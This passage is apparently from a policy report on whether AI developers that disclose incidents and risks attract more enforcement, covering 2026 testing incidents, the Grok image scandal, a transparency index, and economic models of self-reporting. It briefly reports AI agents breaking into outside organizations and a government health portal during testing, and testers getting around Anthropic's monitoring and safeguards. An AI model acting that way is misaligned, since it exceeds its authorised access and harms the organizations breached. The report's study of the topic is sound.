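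The FTC has shown it is willing to investigate both companies. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent, but not Anthropic. The agency was interested in children, and many young people used those companies' chatbots. Its choice of targets a year later probably also depended on the subject rather than on a general preference for investigating companies that disclose more.

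### Disclosure, severity or delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their incidents and attracted the most official attention, but Meta's case is the main evidence against concluding that disclosure caused that attention. Meta announced its incident only six days after Anthropic, yet it appears to have received no comparable demand, so early disclosure alone evidently doesn't bring an investigation. However, Meta's incident was less alarming, involving one organization, and Meta disclosed it after the other two companies had already attracted attention.

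Severity explains the scrutiny of OpenAI better than openness does. Its agents may have accessed more than 100 organizations, and they breached a government health portal. OpenAI would very likely have faced scrutiny from the AI Office, the FTC and California even if it had published much less. The same explanation fits Meta, which had the smallest known incident and received no known demand from authorities.

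Severity doesn't fully explain the difference in scrutiny between Anthropic and Google. Each had models that broke into three organizations through the same flaw at the same testing firm. Anthropic searched for its incidents, described them at length and urged other developers to do the same. Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper found out. Anthropic then received a European information request about its incidents, but as far as anyone knows, Google did not.

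This is the best evidence from 2026 that openness can attract scrutiny. It isn't conclusive, because Google may have received a request that nobody reported, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in during August. Google also confirmed its incidents only three weeks before Virkkunen mentioned the requests, while the AI Office could have been studying Anthropic's account since July. The AI Office may not have reached Google yet. In that case, Google's silence would have delayed a request rather than prevented it. A delay is still useful to a company, especially if the first cases settle whether the AI Act covers testing at all.

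Anthropic's disclosure probably moved it toward the front of the European AI Office's queue, but the office would probably have become interested in the Irregular incidents eventually. At least five companies, including Irregular, knew about them, as did the organizations the models had broken into, and Google's involvement stayed secret for less than two months.

Officials don't appear to be mainly punishing delay. Google waited the longest of the four to disclose the Irregular incidents and spoke only after a reporter had called, but no official has publicly penalized it for that. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach is better evidence that delay can hurt a company, since OpenAI had to apologize to a government. However, the American and European inquiries into OpenAI concern many other things, so we can't tell from them how much the month's delay hurt it.

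Officials have threatened to punish delay more than they have punished it. That is a problem for the White House mandate, because developers will notice how little happened to Google. A penalty for hiding an incident can encourage disclosure only if officials use it, as regulators did against Cruise.

### Anthropic's feud with the government

The Trump administration was in conflict with Anthropic months before any of these incidents became public. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused a condition that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

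Anthropic challenged the government in court, and a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of significant harm to its reputation no matter how the dispute ends.

The hostility intensified just before the FTC's demands. Trump attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media in September. On September 24, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the president's supporters were trying to present Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". The FTC confirmed its investigation six days later. Walker reported that around that time FTC chair Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into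 supporting rules that would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors.

Anthropic published an embarrassing report on October 9, received a demand for documents on October 14, and received a demand for testimony on October 26. This timing alone doesn't show that the government was punishing the company for disclosure. The government had already told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and it might have sent both demands even if the company had published nothing.

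Politics can't fully explain the scrutiny either. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day, although it wasn't in a similar fight with the Pentagon. European officials didn't share the administration's grievances, and they are preparing cases against both Anthropic and OpenAI. The feud makes the FTC's demands weaker evidence that disclosure attracts enforcement, but it does little to explain why Anthropic and Google have been treated differently in Europe.

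### What Anthropic warned investors about

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that its public positions, stated values, policy advocacy and executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential political figures. The company warned that it might face investigations or selective enforcement that similar rivals would not, and that the government might treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes its warning that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety.

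This is a claim about advocacy, and it differs from the claim that regulators punish companies for publishing what their models do wrong. A developer could publish every bad test result without commenting on legislation, or lobby for strict laws while publishing hardly anything about its own models. Anthropic does a lot of both, so the two effects are hard to separate in its case. The clearest evidence about motive, the district court's finding of retaliation, came from a dispute over military contracts and public statements, not over a system card or an incident report.

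The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was treated unfairly, because securities law encourages companies to list anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list of disputes with the federal government included the FTC's inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and a White House framework for testing models before release. Some of these would also affect its competitors.

Still, a developer can have trouble keeping the two kinds of speech separate. Anthropic's incident reports support its argument that governments should regulate advanced AI, because they give examples of what can go wrong. An official who thinks AI companies are trying to frighten the public, as Ferguson does, could easily read an incident report as lobbying. Anthropic could become less political by commenting on fewer bills, but it would still have to publish accounts of its models breaking into other organizations,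 and those would alarm people whatever it said about the law.

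## Developers ranked by openness compared with the enforcement they faced

The testing incidents allow a comparison of four developers over a few months. A broader test is whether, across the industry, developers that publish more have faced more enforcement since 2023. That test requires outsiders to score each developer's openness. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023.

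### How the index scores a developer

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about them and their flagship models. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer monitors that use. A developer earns a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail.

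Seven developers wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Developers could then object or publish more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The index therefore partly rewards companies for participating.

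IBM scored 95, far ahead of Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though the researchers also made some questions stricter.

### Openness about risk

These totals are a poor measure of how much a developer discloses about risks. The index has nine questions about computing power and its environmental cost but only five about risks. A developer can earn points by publishing its water use, but that information wouldn't help a lawyer whose client was hurt by a chatbot. DeepSeek scored three points less than OpenAI overall, partly because it described its model's design and hardware. On the risk questions, OpenAI earned three points and DeepSeek one.

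A fairer measure for this purpose combines the index's 17 questions on risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release. OpenAI earned 12 of the 17 points and Anthropic 11, compared with 6 for Google and none for xAI. On this measure, OpenAI rises from seventh place to second, behind IBM.

Even these 17 points are a crude measure, because a developer gets the same point for a brief risk evaluation as for a system card hundreds of pages long, as long as both meet the standard. The index also scored models from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't count the incident reports of 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel graded Anthropic B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B-, Meta D+, xAI D, and DeepSeek and Mistral D-. These grades put the companies in roughly the same order, but they also reflect the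 companies' positions on legislation and superintelligence.

Twelve of the 13 developers in the Stanford index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, which would explain some of this gap. They didn't test the idea, and their summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), attributes the differences between developers mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency. OpenAI earned 12 of the 17 points and xAI earned none, although both are subject to much the same American law.

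### Counting the official steps

The table below covers January 2023 to early December 2026 and counts only actions by government authorities concerning a model or chatbot that the developer made. It therefore excludes New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta over its social networks and the European Commission's preliminary finding on scam advertisements, reported in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also excludes the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, advertising records and treatment of researchers, as well as all disputes over competition, copyright and government contracts.

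This comparison leaves out private lawsuits because they depend heavily on how many people use a product. It also leaves out demands that went to the whole industry. An authority appears only once in a developer's list of investigations, however many letters it sent.

Export controls are a borderline case of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026 and later similarly restricted an OpenAI model. The table omits both orders because they restricted powerful models without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

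| Developer | Index score (of 100) | Risk points (of 17) | Requests and investigations | Government lawsuits | Fines and blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 16 | None known | None known | None known |
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | FTC, EU AI Office | None known | None known |
| Google | 41 | 6 | FTC, Ireland | None known | None known |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | FTC, EU AI Office, Italy, Florida, California, a coalition of states | 11 states | Block in Italy, and a €15 million fine that a court annulled; small fine in South Korea |
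| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Two Italian authorities, South Korea | None known | Block in Italy |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | FTC, Texas | None known | Temporary ban in Brazil on training with users' data |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | None known | None known | None known |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | FTC, European Commission, Ireland, Paris prosecutors, two UK regulators, California | 2 states | Temporary blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia |

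"None known" means that no enforcement step has become public. The lists of investigations are incomplete because they leave out many smaller inquiries by national privacy authorities, particularly into OpenAI and DeepSeek.

In some of these cases, officials acted because a company had disclosed too little. In 2023 South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting the ChatGPT data breach late. Italy's consumer authority investigated DeepSeek in 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings.

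### What xAI had published about Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network, X. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, took over xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

xAI disclosed more after releasing the model that the index scored. In August 2025 it published a short model card for Grok 4 and an updated safety framework covering malicious use and loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework defined catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, but had no procedure for using its thresholds to decide whether to release a model. The harm from fake nude pictures would fall far below such thresholds.

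The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires X, as a very large platform, to assess each year how its services could cause harm across society. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it, but the European Commission hasn't yet decided.

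Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### The image scandal and what followed

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. People began posting photographs of real women and children on X and asking Grok to undress them. During one 24-hour period, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. Researchers estimated that it made about three million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. They could make these estimates without xAI's help because the images appeared publicly on X.

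The company first said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It then limited the image tools on X to paying users. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app could still make these edits.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok that month. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of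 private exchange with a chatbot. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation.

California's attorney general began investigating xAI in mid-January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In February, Paris prosecutors who were already investigating X searched its offices there.

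Sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website after the January measures. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens there, depicting celebrities and an American politician. SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, estimated in its securities filing that the legal risks linked to Grok came to more than €460 million, over 30 times the fine that Italy had tried to impose on OpenAI.

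Meanwhile, xAI tried to blame its users. It sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. At the time, plaintiffs in other lawsuits, including three teenagers who had filed a class action in March, blamed xAI itself.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the renamed xAI on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia accuses the companies of leaving out safeguards that most competitors use and of misleading the public in January about their repairs. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

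Both states relied heavily on investigative journalism, as one would expect in a case against a company that had published so little about risk. But Virginia also quoted one of xAI's few substantial disclosures, the system prompts that tell Grok how to behave. These instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. xAI had started publishing its prompts in May 2025 to regain trust, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Model behavior, which includes system prompts, was xAI's best topic on the Stanford index, with three points out of four.

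The prompts gave Virginia useful evidence about the companies' intentions, but they are very unlikely to have caused the lawsuit, because millions of people had already seen the images or read about them. If xAI had kept the prompts private, the state would probably have sued anyway and demanded them in discovery.

Despite its silence, xAI has not yet paid much in penalties. Neither Rankin nor Vergnolle, writing in late November and early December, reports a fine over the images, and the Commission had not decided its case as of December 3. The Commission could still penalize X for omitting Grok from its risk reports if it agrees that Grok should have been covered.

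### Reading the table with care

OpenAI and xAI have the longest lists of official steps. One ranks second in the index for openness about risk and the other is tied for last, so the table shows no simple relationship between disclosure and enforcement.

Government lawsuits support the claim that openness attracts enforcement only if OpenAI is included. Eleven states have sued developers among the four with the most risk points (IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and all 11 sued OpenAI. Two states have sued developers among the other four, both against xAI. Without OpenAI, the less open group has more government lawsuits than the more open group, which has none.

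Counting by state also exaggerates the difference. If the eight near-identical October suits count as one action and the two similar suits against xAI count as another, OpenAI faced four actions and xAI faced one, so the pattern still depends entirely on OpenAI.

Adjusting for audience puts xAI ahead of OpenAI in the number of states suing per user. About 1.4 states have sued OpenAI per 100 million users, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025. The rate for xAI is about 2.4, based on an estimated 83.5 million monthly Grok users. The gap would be wider if OpenAI's figure were also monthly, because ChatGPT has more users in a month than in a week. This calculation is rough because each state decides once whether to sue a company, however many users the company has.

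By the same adjustment, Google has faced little state enforcement for the size of its audience. Its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users in late 2025, in the same range as ChatGPT, but no state is known to have sued Google over it. Google also earned half as many risk points as OpenAI. The comparison between the two companies is the best evidence in the table that openness draws more enforcement, but an obvious alternative explanation is that far more families have publicly blamed ChatGPT for deaths. Gemini has also been blamed for a death, in a lawsuit that a father filed against Google in March 2026 over his son's suicide after months of conversations with the app.

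Because Claude has a smaller audience, Anthropic may well have attracted more investigations per user than OpenAI. That would fit the idea that its disclosures drew attention. But the table lists only requests and investigations for Anthropic. Without those, it has faced no more enforcement than IBM or Mistral, and neither Google nor Meta has been sued by a government over its models. The table therefore shows Anthropic being harmed for its openness only if requests and investigations count as harm. They do take lawyers' fees and executives' time, but they are a much smaller burden than a lawsuit from 11 states.

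Fines allow almost no comparison, because the only one in the table that still stands is South Korea's fine against OpenAI for reporting late. Italy has also fined Luka and Character.AI's developer, two chatbot companies that the index doesn't score. Both had published less about risk than OpenAI, so including them would add fines to the less open companies' record.

IBM's clean record is weak evidence that openness protects companies from enforcement. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell to businesses are considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers. Companies that sell to businesses also have few teenage users and little reason to build a companion chatbot. Adding Writer and AI21 Labs to the table would make openness appear protective, but the difference in customers is a likelier explanation.

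Scores from a single year also don't show changes in what companies disclose. Among the six developers in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Official scrutiny of OpenAI grew over the same period. The company may have disclosed less because of that scrutiny, or for unrelated commercial reasons.

### What a sound study would need

A better study would compare incidents instead of companies. Eight developers are too few to separate the effect of openness from the effects of audience, severity and politics, but they have probably had hundreds of incidents between them.

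The list of incidents would have to come from outside the companies, from sources such as victims, security researchers, hospitals and journalists. In 2025, for example, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. The Future of Life Institute collects such cases, but it relies mainly on public information and warns that companies control much of what outsiders can see. Independent testers could reduce that problem by running the same tests on every developer's model.

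With such a list, researchers could measure openness directly. Suppose outsiders discover 20 serious incidents at each of two developers, and one developer had already disclosed 15 of them while the other had disclosed 2. Their disclosure rates would be 75 and 10 percent. These rates avoid the main flaw in comparing investigations per reported incident, because they don't depend on how many incidents each company chose to look for.

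The study would also need the dates when the developer learned of each incident, told officials, and told the public, and the date when each authority first acted. Researchers could then check whether authorities were more likely to act in the months after a developer disclosed an incident than after someone else exposed a similar one. Free Systems' *Model Cards* already tracks what AI labs disclose in system cards from one generation of models to the next.

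Dates for official steps are harder to obtain because regulators keep many of their requests private, but freedom of information laws can help. Ofcom told a member of the public in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI over AI-generated intimate images. Researchers could send the same question to every authority about every developer, including those that have never appeared in the news.

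## How expected penalties change the decision to test and to publish

Even a perfect study of past incidents would show only how officials reacted to what they learned. A developer has to predict that reaction when it decides whether to look for hazards and whether to publish the ones it finds. Economists have studied the same decisions for polluters and makers of dangerous products, and much of what they found can be shown with simple arithmetic.

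### When publishing costs less than hiding

Suppose a developer's tests reveal a hazard in a model that people already use. The developer can publish the finding or hide it. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- F, the penalty for the hazard itself, including fines, damages and legal fees
- a, the chance of enforcement if the developer publishes
- m, the share of the penalty that authorities and courts take off because the developer was open
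- q, the chance that a hidden finding surfaces anyway, for example through a leak or a lawsuit
- K, the extra penalty for having hidden it

On average, publishing costs a(1 − m)F and hiding costs q(F + K). A developer that cares only about these costs will publish if

a(1 − m)F < q(F + K).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine F is 100, the chance a of being fined after publishing is 0.6, the chance q of being caught hiding a result is 0.2, and the extra penalty K for hiding it is 100. Hiding then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 40. Publishing has an expected cost of 0.6 × 100 × (1 − m) = 60(1 − m), where m is the fraction taken off the fine for openness. If openness earns no reduction, publishing costs 60, so the developer keeps quiet. Publishing costs less than hiding only if m exceeds one third.

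The next table keeps F at 100 and a at 0.6, and shows the reduction a developer would need for publishing to be the cheaper choice.

| Chance that a hidden finding surfaces | No extra penalty for hiding | Extra penalty of 100 | Extra penalty of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 83 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 20 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent | None |
| 40 percent | 33 percent | None | None |

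A government that doesn't want to forgive much can therefore get the same result by making secrets harder to keep, for instance by protecting employees who report them.

The invented value of *a* may be far too high. If it were one in 400, roughly the figure for European breach notices, publishing would cost 0.25 in this example and hiding would cost 40, so no reduction would be needed. Nobody knows the right figure for AI developers, whose disclosures have so far led to many more questions than penalties. But a developer acts on its own estimate, and one that overestimates the risk may hide findings it could have published safely.

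### How large a reduction makes sense

The condition above adapts one from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In that paper's model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a reduced sanction for sure, or stay silent and risk the full one. People report if the reduced sanction is no larger than the full sanction multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 20 percent and the full fine is 100, they report only if the reduced fine is 20 or less. The reduction must be at least 80 percent, much more than the one third above, because in this model reporting always leads to a sanction and hiding carries no extra penalty.

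A penalty reduction can also be too large. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for people who report about equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. People then have the same reason as before to avoid causing harm, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who come forward. If m were 0.9 in the invented example, publishing a hazard would cost the developer only 6, which would give it less reason to prevent hazards before release.

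Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses while the police have little evidence should get a large reduction in punishment, and someone who confesses when the police have nearly solved the case should get a small one. Similarly, a developer's finding might have a 20 percent chance of surfacing while nobody outside suspects anything and a 90 percent chance once a reporter calls. The expected penalty for hiding it would then be 180, and the developer would publish without any reward.

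Kaplow and Shavell thought that the penalty reductions offered in practice were often too small to persuade people to report. The EU's treatment of breach notices fits that description.

The model also leaves out that AI developers answer to many authorities and to private plaintiffs. Suppose 40 of the 100 in penalties would go to a regulator and 60 to injured users. If the regulator halves its share, the total falls by only 20 percent. That is less than the one-third cut the developer needs to disclose, so it still hides the finding.

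### Choosing not to test

Nobody can accuse a developer that never tested of concealing a result, and it may avoid punitive damages. Suppose not testing lowers the penalty from 100 to 80 and removes the extra penalty for hiding. If the hazard still has a 20 percent chance of surfacing, the expected penalty is 16. Publishing carries an expected penalty of 30 even if openness halves the penalty, and openness would have to reduce the penalty by more than 73 percent to bring that below 16.

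The developer can't know before testing whether a model has the hazard, but not testing is still cheaper than testing and publishing. If one model in four has the hazard, testing and publishing costs an average of 7.5 per model, plus the cost of the tests, while not testing costs an average of 4.

Heavier penalties don't solve the problem. Doubling every penalty in the example doubles the advantage of ignorance over publishing, from 14 to 28. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, described a similar effect for companies liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its employees deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest and punish the company for them. If the added exposure outweighs the deterrence, a company facing strict liability may monitor less.

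An AI developer that tests its models creates records and witnesses. If the hazard had only a 15 percent chance of surfacing in an untested model, the expected cost of not testing would be 12 instead of 16.

Many companies audit themselves for violations of pollution rules, but commentators have long suspected that others avoid doing so for fear that the findings will be used against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, treat looking for violations and correcting them as separate decisions that each need an incentive. They propose making a company's fine depend on how hard it investigated.

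### What makes testing worthwhile

The strongest reason to test is that developers can repair the hazards they find. Suppose an unrepaired hazard would cost the developer 50 in lost customers and further injury claims, and a repair costing 10 would prevent 40 of that loss, for a net gain of 30. Testing and publishing would then cost the developer nothing overall, while not testing would still cost 16.

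Charnock and colleagues argue that companies using their own models internally have an interest in identifying worrying uses before these lead to serious incidents or enforcement. They mention a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

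But the chance to repair a hazard is a much more reliable reason to test than to publish. A repaired hazard hurts fewer people, so outsiders are less likely to discover that it existed. If the repair halves the chance of exposure to 10 percent, hiding costs 20 before counting the value of the repair, and m would have to exceed two thirds for publishing to be the better choice. Otherwise, the developer does best to test, fix the problem and say nothing. This is especially easy for a company that can update its model for every user without announcing anything. Models of environmental auditing lead to similar results. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) summarizes one in which companies audit only if they intend to repair what they find, and some never report the violations they have repaired.

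The law can change the calculation in at least three ways. It can require tests, and an expected fine of 20 for skipping them would raise the cost of ignorance from 16 to 36. It can treat a company as knowing what a careful company would have discovered, as US product safety rules do, so that ignorance costs as much as hiding. Or it can follow Pfaff and Sanchirico and set lower penalties for companies that investigated. If a developer that tested faced a basic penalty of 50 instead of 100, publishing would cost 15, just below the 16 for ignorance.

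The table uses the same invented numbers, with openness halving the penalty. A negative figure means that the developer comes out ahead.

| Situation | Test and publish | Test and hide | Don't test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 | 40 | 16 | Don't test |
| A repair worth 30 to the developer | 0 | 10 | 16 | Test and publish |
| The same repair, which also halves the chance of exposure | 0 | −10 | 16 | Test and hide |
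| An expected fine of 20 for not testing | 30 | 40 | 36 | Test and publish |
| Ignorance treated as knowledge | 30 | 40 | 40 | Test and publish |
| Basic penalty halved for developers that test | 15 | 30 | 16 | Test and publish |

For decades, lawmakers have used rules that reduce or remove a company's liability if it acts to deter wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) observed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that such rules were replacing strict corporate liability in many areas, particularly criminal law.

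Each approach has a weakness. A developer can satisfy a duty to test with an easy test, and officials may not know enough to demand a hard one. Treating a developer's ignorance as knowledge works only if a court can say what a careful developer would have found, which is difficult for new hazards. Rewarding investigation requires someone to judge effort, and a developer can run thousands of tests without testing for its worst problem.

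A repair can also be worth much less to the developer than to everyone else. Customers may leave a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but the victims of a biological attack planned with a model's help may never have been the developer's customers. They might also suffer more damage than the developer could pay for. The developer's private reasons to test could therefore be weakest for the most dangerous hazards.

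### When a duty to publish discourages testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that don't know how risky their products are but can pay to find out. In the model, companies pay to find out more often when they may keep bad news to themselves than when the law makes them publish whatever they learn.

Suppose a test costs 3 and a good result is as likely as a bad one. A good result would raise profits by 10 once customers heard about it, and a bad one would lower them by 8. If the developer has to publish either result, the test is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't run it. If the developer can stay silent about a bad result, the test is worth 5 and the developer runs it.

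Customers may be better off with either a duty to publish or a voluntary system. A duty to publish gives them everything companies know, but companies may know less. Under a voluntary system, companies publish more good results, which helps customers choose safer products, but customers don't see the worst results. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either effect can be larger, and they couldn't find simple conditions that determine which one is.

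They also found that liability can make the choice of rule irrelevant. If companies must compensate customers fully for every injury, regardless of fault, customers have no reason to care how risky a product is, and publishing a bad result doesn't reduce sales. Companies still benefit from testing because it helps them set prices that cover their future liability. This result applies poorly to chatbots because no payment fully compensates a family for a death.

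Polinsky and Shavell reach a more encouraging result when they consider precautions that customers can take. A company that pays for injuries wants its customers to use the product safely, so it may choose to publish even bad news. A liable chatbot developer might warn people that the chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, because the warning could prevent injuries it would otherwise have to pay for.

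The model leaves out one of the main reasons AI developers test, which is to make their products safer. Companies in the model can use what they learn only to set prices and inform customers. Each company also sells a different product, so it can't learn about its own product from another company's findings. AI developers, however, share many hazards, as the 2026 testing incidents showed. If companies in the model could fix the problems they found, they would have more reason to test under either rule. The effect of adding shared hazards is less certain, because a developer might wait for a competitor's results instead of testing.

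Polinsky and Shavell think a government should make companies publish everything they find if it can control how much they test. They doubt that officials know enough to control testing well. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Rules for testing AI models would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster.

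### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman made the well-known argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that companies should publish bad results even without legal pressure, because customers will suspect the worst of a seller that could prove its quality and doesn't. Paul Milgrom made a similar argument the same year in *Good News and Bad News*.

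Suppose five developers have tested their models for the same fault and found failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, 3 percent. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 percent then publish to show that they are better than that. Customers now assume that the silent developers average 4 percent, so the one with 3 percent publishes. The silent average rises to 4.5 percent, and the developer with 4 percent publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, so customers can infer that its rate is 5 percent. Economists call this unraveling.

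The process can stop early if some developers haven't tested. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no results. Suppose the example also includes five untested developers, each with an expected failure rate of 3 percent. The developers with rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent still publish. The silent group is now the five untested developers and those with rates of 4 and 5 percent, and its average is about 3.4 percent. The developer with 4 percent would look worse if it published, so it stays silent.

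Customers now think the untested developers are worse than they are, so these developers would like to prove that they aren't hiding test results. But they can hardly prove that they have none. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this either, whereas a government can demand documents and take testimony under oath.

The unraveling argument also assumes that publishing brings no penalty. Suppose the expected legal cost of publishing hurts a developer as much as a failure rate one percentage point higher would. In the group of ten, the developer with a 3 percent rate no longer publishes, and only the two with the best results still do. Enforcement against disclosed hazards can therefore deter developers with average results from publishing, even though customers would have rewarded them for it.

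The pressure to disclose also depends on customers noticing when a company publishes nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, shows that companies have less reason to disclose if even a small fraction of customers naively assume that every product is safe. Teenagers who download a chatbot are unlikely to ask why its developer never published a self-harm score, though a bank choosing a model for its staff might.

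This account fits the Stanford transparency index's finding that nearly all developers published capability tests, while most did not publish risk evaluations at release. A developer that published no capability scores would probably lose customers, who would assume that its model was weak. Withholding risk evaluations seems to hurt a developer less, either because customers give them less attention or because publishing them brings legal dangers.

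### What happened to polluters that reported themselves

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy has encouraged companies to report their own violations by reducing penalties for those that qualify. The program offers some of the best evidence on whether regulators pursue companies that come forward.

Stafford examined about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules, of which 325 had reported a violation in 2001. She estimated that reporting cut a typical facility's chance of an inspection in 2002 from 1.87 percent to 0.04 percent. Averaged over all facilities, reporting reduced the chance by about four fifths. Facilities with a violation on their record in the previous five years benefited most in absolute terms. For a typical one, the chance fell from 15.33 percent to 0.08 percent.

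The 325 facilities weren't typical, because facilities that expected more inspections were more likely to report. Field, Lowry and Shu faced the same problem in their study of shareholder suits. Stafford addressed it by estimating the decision to report and the chance of inspection together. To separate the two, she used state laws that protect companies from civil penalties for violations they report. These laws should encourage reporting without directly affecting whom officials inspect. With so few reporting facilities, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

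The penalty laws also allow a rough test of the disclosure model. A typical facility had about a 0.02 percent chance of reporting in a given year, and that chance roughly doubled in states with immunity from civil penalties. Laws that only kept audit documents out of legal proceedings had no detectable effect. Facilities that officials had ignored for five years were less likely to report, which is consistent with a low chance of getting caught discouraging reporting.

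Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had reported violations with similar ones that hadn't, for a total of 19,986. Each match came from the same industry and had the same history of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They then followed the facilities for up to five years. Those that had reported violations had fewer inspections and fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals afterward.

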